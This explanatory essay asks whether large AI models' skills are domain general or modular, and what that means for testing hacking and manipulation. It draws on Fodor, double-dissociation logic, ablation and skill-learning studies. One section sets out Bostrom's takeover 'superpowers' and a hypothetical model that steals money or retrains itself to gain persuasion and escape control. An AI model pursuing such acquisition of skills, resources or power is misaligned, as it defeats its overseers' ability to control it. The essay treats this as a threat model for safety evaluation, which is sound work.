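# Whether capabilities in large AI models are domain general or modular, and why it matters for safety

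## What "domain general" and "modular" mean, and how to tell them apart

The same large AI model may write software, check a proof, draft a complaint to a landlord and talk a customer out of cancelling a subscription. A capability is what a model can do with the right prompt, tools and motivation, as distinct from a propensity, which is what it tends to do when free to do otherwise. A capability is domain general if it serves many domains, which are classes of task with a common subject matter. It is modular if it belongs to one domain and can work, or fail, largely on its own. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s over which description fits the human mind, and much of their vocabulary carries over to trained networks.

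Suppose a company trains a model heavily on code and mathematics, testers find that it can break into computer networks, and someone asks whether it can also manipulate people. Much of this has already happened. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, started a security programme in April because of capabilities it saw in a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks; according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, its hacking skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute first tested models' hacking ability with chat questions, then with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately weakened system to find hidden text, and later with simulated multi-step attacks. When the institute directed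 Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

A capture-the-flag challenge tests hacking and has no person in it to deceive, so a high score doesn't by itself show whether a model can manipulate people. This matters for safety because nobody can test a model for everything. A high hacking score is also a warning about manipulation if one general ability underlies both skills, but if the skills are separate, evaluators need to test manipulation directly.

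Hacking and manipulation fall under different kinds of competence. Technical competence is skill with code, mathematics and science, such as predicting what a short Python function will output. Strategic competence is skill at planning among agents with goals of their own, such as deciding how much to offer a seller who may or may not have another buyer. Social competence is skill at understanding and influencing people. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which one person takes credit for another's work and the model must infer that the other is angry. This requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. It tests understanding but not influence, so a model could do well at it without being able to persuade anyone. The categories also overlap in practice. A hacker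 who gets a password by posing as the IT department uses social skill for a technical end.

### How a large model is built and trained

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the list for "she" can include information from a name three sentences back. The other part consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a single number, called its activation. Training changes the weights, also called parameters. The six models that Han and colleagues studied have between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters.

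The layers pass information through a shared running total called the residual stream. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) describes how each layer updates it. If x is the stream at some point, the attention units h of a layer change it to x′ = x + Σh(x), and the neurons m then change it to x′ + m(x′). Each part reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so a neuron in the fortieth layer can in principle use anything the first thirty-nine layers have added. Many recent models also divide the neurons of a layer into groups called experts and send each token to only a few of these groups. Developers do this largely for efficiency, and despite the name, an expert need not correspond to a subject such as chemistry or law.

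Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous, varied body of text, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The text includes family quarrels as well as physics papers, so pretraining exercises social and technical skills together. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate a much smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

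For code and mathematics, the grader can be a program that runs the code or checks the answer. Persuasion has no grader that is as easy to run and as reliable. This is probably one reason why progress has been uneven. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found the greatest gains in mathematics, programming, natural science and autonomous operation. It also noted that developers increasingly seek improvement in the stages after pretraining. A model "trained hard on code and mathematics" has usually had a lot of reinforcement learning of this kind.

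### Modules in the strong sense

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave "module" its classic meaning. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, offered no strict definition. He described features that modules tend to have and counted a system as modular if it has them "to some interesting extent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine, in Fodor's order:

1. Domain specificity: the system handles a narrow range of subject matter, such as faces or sentence structure.
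2. Mandatory operation: it runs whether or not its owner wants it to. English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: the rest of the mind receives the result and has no view of the steps.
4. Fast processing: half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it works, the system cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: it delivers cheap, everyday categories, "dog" or "chair" rather than "proton".
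7. Fixed neural architecture: it occupies its own circuitry in the brain.
8. Characteristic breakdowns: damage can disable it and little else, as when a patient loses the ability to recognise faces and is otherwise normal.
9. Characteristic development: it matures on a schedule, as language does, with single words at around twelve months.

Fodor called encapsulation "perhaps the most important aspect of modularity". The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point different ways. A viewer who measures the lines knows they are equal, but they still look unequal because the visual system cannot use that knowledge.

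Encapsulation is easy to confuse with domain specificity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them as two different limits on the flow of information. Domain specificity limits what a mechanism accepts as input, while encapsulation limits what other information it can use to process that input. For example, a mechanism that responds only to faces is domain specific. It would not be encapsulated if it could also use a person's knowledge that her brother is abroad this week to rule out that a man she sees in the street is him.

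Some of the nine features do little to distinguish the parts of a trained network. Operation is mandatory almost everywhere, because every neuron computes on every token whether or not this helps, except in experts that the token skips. No part develops on an innate schedule either, because training normally starts from random weights. But networks can still differ in domain specificity, encapsulation, dedicated circuitry and selective breakdown, and researchers can test for all four.

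### Modules in the weaker sense

Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but reasoning was not. Many defenders of "massive modularity", who have since argued that reasoning is modular too, use a less demanding definition of the word. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define a module by functional specialisation, meaning that it does a particular job and processes information in a way suited to that job. They attribute this specialisation to evolution, whereas in a neural network it would have to come from training.

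A system can be a module in this sense and still fail Fodor's main test, encapsulation. Barrett and Kurzban distinguish the information a mechanism can access from the information it can process. A mechanism for judging how often things happen might have access to information from all over the mind but process only information in the form of frequencies. This mechanism is weakly modular because it is specialised, but it is not encapsulated because it has access to information from elsewhere in the mind.

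Large models seem to be an example of this. Han and colleagues found that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on largely different neurons, but those neurons sit side by side in the same layers and read from the same stream. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes systems that can use no outside information from systems that can use only some of it. Neural networks may have something like the second, milder restriction. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found that models write features into narrow slices of the stream, which later layers read. A part of the network may therefore use very little of the stream even though it can access all of it.

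In a model that can hack, better planning could improve persuasion if the persuasion module is only specialised, because the module could still use plans made elsewhere in the network. A fully encapsulated module would gain nothing from those improvements.

### Scores, training and internal parts

The claim that capabilities are domain general can mean at least three things. It can mean that models which score well in one domain also tend to score well in another. It can mean that training in one domain improves performance in another, which is called transfer. Or it can mean that the model uses the same internal parts in both domains. Evidence for one of these is not by itself evidence for the others, though people often treat it that way.

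Four hypothetical models differ only in how much data and computing power went into training them. In each model, programming and bargaining use entirely separate neurons, and every tenfold increase in data and computing power adds 20 points to both the programming score and the bargaining score.

| Resources | Programming score | Bargaining score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 100 | 70 | 60 |
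| 1,000 | 90 | 80 |

If C stands for resources, the programming score is 30 + 20 log₁₀C and the bargaining score is 20 + 20 log₁₀C. The scores are perfectly correlated, with bargaining always 10 points lower, even though neither skill contributes to the other. Both depend on C, much as children's shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age.

Now the developer gives the third model more reinforcement learning on code alone. Programming rises from 70 to 88 and bargaining stays at 60, so there is no transfer. Switching off the programming neurons ruins programming and leaves bargaining at 60, so there are no shared parts either. Based on the pattern in the table, a programming score of 88 would predict a bargaining score of 78, which is 18 points too high. A correlation across models reliably predicts a new model's scores only while developers keep making models in the same way, and training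 a model heavily in one domain changes how it is made.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. Two skills might use the same neurons but need different weights, so training on one would damage the other. Han and colleagues suggest that such interference may be why skills end up in separate neurons.

Researchers who study the human mind had already faced a version of this problem. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, asked whether skills confined to one domain come from autonomous modules or from more general abilities applied there. Performance alone may not settle this. Fodor made the related point that two systems can give the same output for every input even if one is a single basic unit and the other is assembled from smaller ones, though inspecting their insides should reveal the difference.

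### Double dissociation

One way to look inside a system is to damage part of it and see which skills suffer. Psychologists have long studied patients whose brains were already injured. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a famous pair of such patients. After surgery on the temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in order. After a head injury, KF had normal long-term learning but could recall only the first of two spoken digits. KF's case was strong evidence against the dominant theory of the 1960s, which held that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory.

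The patients HM and KF together form a double dissociation, in which damage in one case harms skill A and spares skill B, and damage in the other does the reverse. A single case is weaker evidence, because the lost skill may just be harder. For example, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones need not have two reading systems. The equivalent of brain damage in a network is ablation, in which researchers disable some neurons or replace their activations, then run the tests again.

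Even a double dissociation can mislead, because it can seem to appear when a single system handles both tasks. Davies discusses this problem, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice identified. Suppose one system handles both arithmetic and map reading, and that as damage increases, arithmetic holds up at first and then collapses, while map reading declines steadily. A lightly injured patient might score 95 on arithmetic and 70 on maps, and a severely injured one 20 and 40. The first patient is better at arithmetic than at maps, and the second is better at maps than at arithmetic, which could be mistaken for evidence of two systems. The remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task. For a true double dissociation, the lightly injured patient should score higher than the other on arithmetic and lower on maps, but here that patient scores higher on both. By the same rule,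 an experimenter who claims that coding and persuasion use different neurons has to show that ablating the "coding" neurons hurts coding more than ablating the "persuasion" neurons does, and the reverse for persuasion.

That rule excludes only one kind of error. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) points out that two skills may share almost all their components, with each also using one small component that the other doesn't. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. We don't conclude from this that people have a separate digestive system for each food. Back-up strategies can produce the same pattern. A person with an injured right hand can switch to the left to pick fruit but not to write on a blackboard, even though the right hand normally does both jobs.

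Damaged artificial networks have produced double dissociations without having separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reported one between concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning and made more use of the network's feedback loops, while abstract words relied more on its forward connections. Cutting either set of connections therefore hurt one class of word more, though no part of the network was reserved for either class. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism. They attributed these to the tails of a bell curve, since some damaged copies of a network will look selective by chance if there are enough of them.

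Double dissociations can also fail to reveal modules that do exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that this failure is typical of modular systems.

Davies concludes that a double dissociation, like most scientific evidence, shifts the balance between competing explanations but proves nothing by itself. Researchers who study networks can get stronger evidence than those who study patients, because they can ablate any group of neurons in identical copies of one model and report every result, including the unselective ones. This largely answers Juola and Plunkett's objection. Chater's is harder to answer, because two skills may share most of their machinery even if ablation can disrupt either one without the other.

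## The view that one general ability underlies most skills

Fodor described modules in detail partly to argue that thinking doesn't happen in them. Perception and language pass their results to what he called central systems, which work out what to believe and what to do. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a blink with a chess move. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even if you're sure the friend would never hurt you, because that belief can't influence the reflex. A chess move can depend on the state of the game, what the player thinks the opponent expects, and whether the player wants to win.

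Some researchers hold a similar view of large AI models. They think a model that improves at proofs, code and negotiation is mostly improving at one general ability, which it applies to different subjects. If so, a model that plans a network intrusion well will tend to plan a deception well too, because much of the work is the same.

### Why Fodor thought reasoning could not be modular

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Fodor's argument in steps, which reduce to these:

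1. Central systems form our beliefs.
2. Forming beliefs is "isotropic" and "Quinean".
3. An informationally encapsulated system cannot do anything isotropic and Quinean.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. So central systems are not modules.

"Isotropic" means that any belief may be relevant to any other. Fodor took science as his model, where "our botany constrains our astronomy" if anyone can find the connection. In the nineteenth century, for example, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years. This counted against Darwin's theory of evolution, which seemed to need more time. A biology module with no access to astronomy could not have detected this conflict.

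"Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, means that the support for a belief depends on how it fits with all the others. A woman who comes home to an open front door might suspect a burglar or her forgetful son. She will probably prefer the explanation that requires her to change the fewest other beliefs. She can't identify it by examining each explanation on its own.

Planning has both features because plans depend on beliefs. A buyer deciding how much to offer for a house, for example, may need to consider the seller's divorce, next month's interest rates or a remark by the estate agent.

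One could resist the argument by denying that human thinking is so well connected. *too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on Fodor's book, objected that Fodor saw a unity in his own beliefs that the commentator could not find in theirs. Most people can probably think of beliefs they have never compared. But Fodor's argument requires only that thinking be fairly global, which is harder to deny.

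Premise 4 is weaker because the argument doesn't rule out modules like Carruthers's, which can use some outside information. A mind could contain separate modules for reasoning about physics, money and other people, all using a common store of facts.

Defenders of general ability reply that seeing how a fact about the Sun bears on a theory about finches requires something that can handle both subjects. Fodor himself thought that the higher a mental process is, the more it depends on combining information from domains that look unrelated. This makes a general component plausible, but it doesn't show how much that component does, since it might only pass information between specialized components.

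### Whether the argument holds for a transformer

Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, seem well suited to isotropic reasoning. An attention unit working at position i in a text computes

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

where j runs over the positions up to and including i, vⱼ is the information available from position j, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that the unit gives it. The weights add up to 1, and in standard attention each is greater than zero. A peanut allergy mentioned on page 2 can therefore affect a restaurant recommendation on page 90. Some models restrict how far back certain layers can look, but nothing confines medical facts to medical questions.

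This applies to the text in the model's context. Most of a model's knowledge is stored in its weights, and a stored fact affects the answer only if the text activates neurons that add it to the residual stream. A model working on an astronomy problem can't search everything it learned about botany. Writing out its reasoning can bring more facts into the text, but the model must first connect those facts to the problem. Even information in the text makes no practical difference if its attention weight is close enough to zero.

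The Quinean part is more doubtful. No component of a transformer measures how well a conclusion fits with everything the model has learned. Training may produce something that does part of this job, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that many debates about language models can't be settled by the general characteristics of untrained networks and need experiments on trained ones. This seems to apply to Fodor's argument, because the architecture permits global reasoning but only experiments can show how much of it a particular model does.

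Fodor doubted that computational models could explain global reasoning at all. His doubt is related to the frame problem, which *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces to the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes. They asked how a reasoner can deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a robot that rescues its spare battery from a room by pulling out the wagon holding it, without considering that the wagon also holds a bomb. An improved robot tries to deduce every consequence of pulling the wagon and is still working through irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

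Attention deals with part of this problem by brute force. It compares the current position with every earlier one, using a calculation that takes little enough compute to repeat thousands of times, and then gives most of those positions very little weight. Fodor's pessimism about computation now looks excessive, but his reasons for thinking that good reasoning must draw on many domains are unaffected.

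### The argument from human history

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and others have argued from human evolution that people have a general ability. Evolution favoured ancestors who found food, avoided predators and got on with their neighbours, but it never selected for skill at quantum mechanics. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations at 25 years each. People have programmed electronic computers for only three or four generations, which is far too short a time for evolution to build a programming module. People must therefore program using abilities that evolved for something else, and those abilities must be broad enough to cover subjects that no ancestor met.

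In *Superintelligence*, a 2009 essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributed humanity's dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains, which produced every invention and scientific theory. His 2014 book of the same title argues that this dominance came from a slight expansion in mental abilities compared with other animals. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the book's sixth chapter, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect.

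On this view, training an AI model can also produce abilities that nobody selected for. Rewarding a model for writing working code may make it better at planning, which may help it with tasks other than coding. Supporters could cite Claude Mythos Preview, which became skilled at hacking without training on security tasks, although hacking, unlike manipulation, is close to programming.

An alternative explanation for the breadth of human skills is culture. A physicist, for example, spends some twenty years absorbing what other people discovered. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this imitation to the pretraining of a language model, since both let a learner quickly acquire what others have figured out. Learning slows down again when there is nothing left to copy. The reading group's guide raises the similar question of whether humans became powerful by getting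 better at storing and communicating information, rather than by becoming generally more intelligent.

Supporters can answer that learners benefit from culture only if they are able to absorb it. A chimpanzee that grows up in a physicist's house doesn't learn physics. One participant in the reading group pointed out that Stone Age humans spread over the whole planet, as chimpanzees never did, long before schools or books. This shows that people can learn an unusually wide range of things, but an adult who has learned physics may still be hopeless at negotiation. The argument from human history is therefore better evidence for a general ability to learn than for a general ability that makes people good at everything.

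### Using one skill to gain others

Bostrom's book also describes a way for a system to become general even if it starts out narrow. He lists six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world:

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
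| Social manipulation | Winning support, influencing decisions and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom says an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined. He accepts that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, but argues that a system strong in one area could use that strength to acquire the others. For example, an AI that is excellent at AI research but bad with people could build social skills for itself. In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, a commenter suggested that a very persuasive AI could instead get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI that could hack or run a business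 could raise the money for improvements.

This argument would hold even for a system made entirely of separate modules, provided that one of them was good at building or buying new ones. For example, a model that can break into banks but can't keep up a convincing phone call might steal money and hire a confidence trickster, or train a copy of itself on recordings of sales calls. An earlier test showing that the model was unpersuasive would have been correct at the time, but may no longer reflect what the model can do.

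But the conversion takes time, computing power and access that a model may not have, and its developers might notice. The model must also tend to seek new skills. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. If the returns are low, a model that is good at hacking and bad at persuasion may stay that way for a long time.

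### Why varied training might reward general methods

The machine-learning version of this view starts from the fact that a network has to predict an enormous variety of text with a limited number of parameters. To add three-digit numbers, for example, a network could memorise the answers for all 810,000 ordered pairs (900 × 900), or it could learn the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The second method needs far fewer parameters and also works for pairs that were never in the training data.

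The same reasoning might apply across domains. Suppose training uses ten equally common kinds of text. A reusable method that lowers the prediction error by 0.01 on all ten lowers the average error by 0.01, while a specialised method that lowers it by 0.05 on only one kind lowers the average by 0.005. Gradient descent reduces the average error, so it will tend to favour the reusable method.

A single method for tracking who or what holds which information, and when it was last updated, could serve both technical and social skills. A model could use it to work out that if a program copies the value of a into b and then changes a, b keeps the old value. It could use the same method to work out that if Anna leaves her keys on the kitchen table and someone moves them while she is out, she still believes they are on the table.

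Han and colleagues found largely different neurons for formal and social reasoning, which suggests that networks may not learn a shared method for both. A large network may also have room for specialised methods alongside general ones, and training still favours specialised methods wherever they improve predictions. The argument for a shared method is strongest for pretraining, where the text is varied. It's weaker for long reinforcement learning on code alone, which doesn't directly favour methods that also work for reasoning about people.

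### The "deep" world

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is about why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation in models' test scores. It describes an extreme form of the view, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, where one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers in this world can only raise that one ability, and doing so makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent, and models improve at many things together because developers work on each separately.

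AI history includes examples that resemble both specialised and general ability. AlphaGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. But when language models began to improve rapidly, training them to predict loosely filtered web text was enough to beat specialised systems at many language tasks. The text wasn't selected for those tasks, so this is roughly what we would expect if one general ability underlies most skills. It is weaker evidence about skills beyond language, and web text contains so many tasks that the models may have had some practice at most of them.

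Epoch AI points out that test scores look much the same whether or not one general ability underlies most skills, so other evidence is needed to decide between the two views. If one general ability does underlie most skills, the correlation between programming and bargaining should persist when developers change how they train their models. Training in one domain should also improve both neighbouring and distant domains. In the earlier hypothetical example, the extra training on code would have raised the bargaining score from 60 to about 78 instead of leaving it unchanged.

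On this view, tasks with different subject matter should depend on many of the same neurons. Fodor expected something similar of the brain, reasoning that if every process can use all the information, there is little reason for thought to have specialised regions. It should also be hard to remove one skill cleanly. Disabling whatever a model uses to plan a deception should make it worse at planning software projects, and a model that loses a memorised trick should often be able to work it out again.

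Differences in knowledge complicate these predictions. A strong general reasoner who has never read Portuguese tax law will do badly in an exam on it, and deleting a recipe from a model's memory may leave its reasoning intact. Supporters can reasonably say that such gaps don't count against their view, but if they attribute every weak score to missing knowledge, no result could count against it. A fair test would give the model the relevant facts and then check whether it can use them.

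### Generality in the training method

AlphaGo also suggests an objection to the whole view. Gradient descent is a very general training method that can produce a chess player, a translator or a system that reads X-rays, but the chess player can't read X-rays. The generality may lie in the training method, while the trained network may be a specialist or a large collection of specialists. A technical report from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute describes a path to low-risk AI along these lines, in which powerful learners with minimal content of their own make it possible to teach systems specialised knowledge and give them particular tasks.

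The objection also applies to human history. Evolution may have given people a powerful way of learning, which each adult then used to acquire the skills they practised. A deployed model's learning is more limited than a human adult's because its weights usually don't change while people use it. It can't use gradient descent in the middle of a conversation to learn persuasion, even if gradient descent could teach it that skill in training.

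Supporters reply that varied training moves some of the method's generality into the model. A language model can read the rules of a newly invented board game and play it without any change to its weights. Learning from context in this way helps a model predict text, because documents often introduce new names, rules and situations that matter a few lines later. AlphaGo's training did not reward this ability because it covered only Go. The reply makes a convincing case that the trained model has some general ability. It is less clear how far that ability extends, because learning explicit rules from a page is easier than learning to tell when a particular buyer is bluffing.

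Another reply is that general ability doesn't require a single mechanism. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* considers whether generalists might always perform far worse than specialists. It suggests that someone could build a good generalist by networking specialists together, or build a system that is very good at programming specialised parts as it needs them. Such a system could look as capable across domains as one with a single general ability. But its developers could improve the hacking specialist without improving the persuasion specialist, and could perhaps remove either one.

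## The view that skills are separate and acquired one at a time

Some researchers think that a large model's skills, such as coding, proving theorems, bargaining and persuasion, are largely separate, even though nobody designed the model that way. On this view, a model has each skill only because its training included enough practice at it, so a company that improves a model's hacking does little to improve its other skills.

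The oldest arguments for this view are about the human mind. Defenders of massive modularity hold that reasoning and planning consist of specialised systems, and they argue mostly from evolution. A neural network does not inherit modules through genes, so each argument needs re-examining before it is applied to networks trained by gradient descent.

### Specialists against generalists

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argued that natural selection would have favoured a mind made of many specialised systems. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, they reasoned that our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates, and that specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones. A good choice of food has little in common with a good choice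 of mate, and someone who learns by trial and error which berries are poisonous may die in the process.

The philosopher Richard Samuels doubted that this requires many specialised problem-solvers. He suggested that a few general ones with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well, much as one good cook with a hundred recipes can make a hundred dishes.

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, applied the argument to AI. The "iron law" is that a program that makes you clever about one thing makes you stupid about others, so there is no master algorithm for general intelligence. Minds become more capable by bundling "idiot savants", each gifted in one subject, such as spatial relations or facial expressions. The bundle also needs a way to settle which savant is in charge when they conflict, as when Tooby was halfway up a cliff and his terror of falling conflicted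 with his need to reach safety.

Tooby also thought that general intelligence would not appear just because systems got bigger. That forecast now looks wrong, since developers have made models good at many subjects largely by training bigger networks on more text. Tooby could still be right that skills are separate, because a bigger network may just have room for more specialized skills.

Part of the evolutionary argument doesn't apply to gradient descent. Mistakes in training aren't fatal, and a network can make billions of them, so a general learner loses much less by starting from nothing. A specialised method can still beat a general one on tasks that are common enough in training. But Samuels's reply also applies, since a network's weights can hold a very large library of specialised knowledge.

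### The Wason selection task

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show D, F, 3 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other?

The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3, and usually fewer than a quarter get it right. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. About three-quarters of people correctly choose beer and 16, although the two puzzles seem to have the same logical form.

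Familiarity could explain this, since most people know that bars check ages. Cosmides therefore invented a tribe in which a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face, and most people still chose correctly. She then reversed the rule, so that if a man has a tattoo on his face, he eats cassava root. The correct choice is now to check the tattooed man and the man who isn't eating cassava. Most people instead checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, which is logically wrong but would catch someone taking a benefit he isn't entitled to. Cosmides concluded that people have a specialised system for detecting cheats.

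Critics offered other explanations. People also do well with rules about precautions, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, where nobody is cheating anyone. Cosmides and Tooby attributed this to a second specialised system, while others saw a broader skill at reasoning about what people may and must do. Fodor argued in 2000 that the puzzles set different tasks. With the letters, people have to work out whether a rule is true, whereas in the bar they accept the rule and look for someone breaking it. One task could be easier than the other without having its own module. Even Sperber, a leading defender of massive modularity, found with colleagues that careful wording could make people do well on rules that involved no social exchange. They concluded that the task was poor evidence for a cheat detector.

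Brain damage offers a more direct test. Researchers described a patient who had trouble reasoning about social-exchange rules but did much better with precautions. The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied that deficits in reasoning about social exchange come with other social impairments, which suggests that any separate system is broader than a cheat detector. This does little to weaken the modular view on the safety question, because a separate system for social reasoning in general would be enough to make manipulation independent of hacking.

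A language model's performance on the Wason task would be weak evidence, because the puzzle is so famous that the answer probably appears many times in the model's training data.

### Parts that can change separately

Carruthers argued that complex organisms evolve in small steps, and that a step rarely survives if it improves one part but ruins several others. He concluded that complex organisms, and the human mind too, should consist of parts that can change separately. The philosophers James Woodward and Fiona Cowie replied that many traits can't change separately. Having two lungs depends on the same developmental processes as having a left and a right side, and evolution apparently can't enlarge one area of the brain without affecting others.

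A related argument is that if animal minds are modular, and the human mind developed from them through a series of small extensions, then the human mind should be modular too. But many small changes can together remove a feature even if no single change would.

Neither argument applies directly to neural networks. A network that starts from random weights has no animal ancestors, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so it can improve one part and repair the side effects in the same step. But a network may still perform better if its tasks don't interfere with each other. Suppose coding and persuasion both use a single weight w, and the error is (w − 1)² on coding and (w + 1)² on persuasion. The total error is lowest at w = 0, where the error on each task is 1. With a separate weight for each task, set to 1 for coding and −1 for persuasion, both errors are zero. If both tasks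 worked best at w = 1, a second weight would not help.

Gradient descent should therefore separate tasks that conflict and let compatible tasks share parts of the network. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to several small networks out of a pool of thousands. The small networks all had the same design, but training made them specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning. So training can produce specialists without anyone choosing their specialities. However, the engineers had already divided the system into separate networks, and aspects of grammar are much narrower than domains like hacking.

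### Search and routing

Carruthers also argued that a mind would be too slow if every decision required searching everything it knew, so each mental process must be unable to reach some of that information. Samuels replied that a system can have access to a whole database without reading all of it, as people do when they use a library catalogue. Even if every process had restricted access, it wouldn't follow that every process was a module.

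Transformers support Samuels's position, because the argument from slowness fails for neural networks. For a text of a given length, a model does roughly the same amount of computation per token whatever the subject, so learning botany doesn't make it slower at astronomy. Search becomes a problem again when a model has thousands of possible proofs to explore, but judging well which ones look promising can narrow the search without restricting what the model can access.

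Fodor objected that if a mind contains only specialised systems, something must still recognise that a sentence is, say, a threat and not a sum, and send it to the right system. Whatever does this must handle every subject, so at least one part of the mind isn't specialised. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett answered that nothing needs to direct the inputs. Perception could place its results in a shared workspace, where each specialised system processes only what fits it, as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape.

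Barrett's proposal resembles how a transformer works. Every neuron reads from the residual stream and responds strongly only to patterns that match its weights. Mixture-of-experts networks do contain a router that handles every subject, but it is a tiny part of the model and only assigns tokens to experts. Fodor's objection is therefore weaker against modules in networks than against modules in brains.

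### Acquiring skills in sequence

During training a model's average error usually falls smoothly, which doesn't look like acquiring one skill after another. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that the smooth curve is an average over many small jumps, each of which adds a discrete skill. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, developed the idea further. They define a "quantum" as a reusable computation that the network either has or lacks, and estimate the time it takes to acquire one as

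T ∝ κ / p

where p is the share of training examples that need the computation and κ is its difficulty, given what the network can already do. Suppose 10% of examples need a coding skill with a difficulty of 5, and 1% need a bargaining skill with a difficulty of 2. The times are in the ratio 50 to 200, so the network learns the coding skill first even though it's harder.

Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 puzzles that appeared at different frequencies. For each puzzle, the network had to determine whether exactly one of two particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s was a 1, and it had to discover which two digits mattered. Its error on each puzzle fell suddenly, at a different time for each, and it generally learned the common puzzles first. The average error took 22.6 times as long to fall as the error on a typical puzzle. An evaluator who watched only the average could not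 have told which puzzles the network could solve.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares learning to a row of falling dominoes, in which each skill is learned only after the one before it. Learning n skills then takes time proportional to n, but a modular design can reduce this to the square root of n. For 100 skills, that would cut the time from 100 units to roughly 10. This is the nearest equivalent in networks to Cosmides and Tooby's claim that specialised systems are more efficient. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that skills become effectively independent when a network learns common ones much faster than rare ones, because they then have little chance to interact. The paper presents part of this explanation as speculation.

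All of this evidence comes from small artificial tasks, and a network that learns two skills at different times may still store them in the same place. The units in Minniti and colleagues' theory are also reusable. For example, a network that has learned to square a number can get x⁸ by squaring three times. But whether the network built on simpler skills depended on how often it saw each kind of puzzle in training. It learned a simple puzzle before the compound puzzle containing it when the two came up about equally often, but when compound puzzles came up five times as often, it learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route. Very heavy training on one task may therefore produce a skill that doesn't build on simpler ones.

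### Competence as a mass of detail

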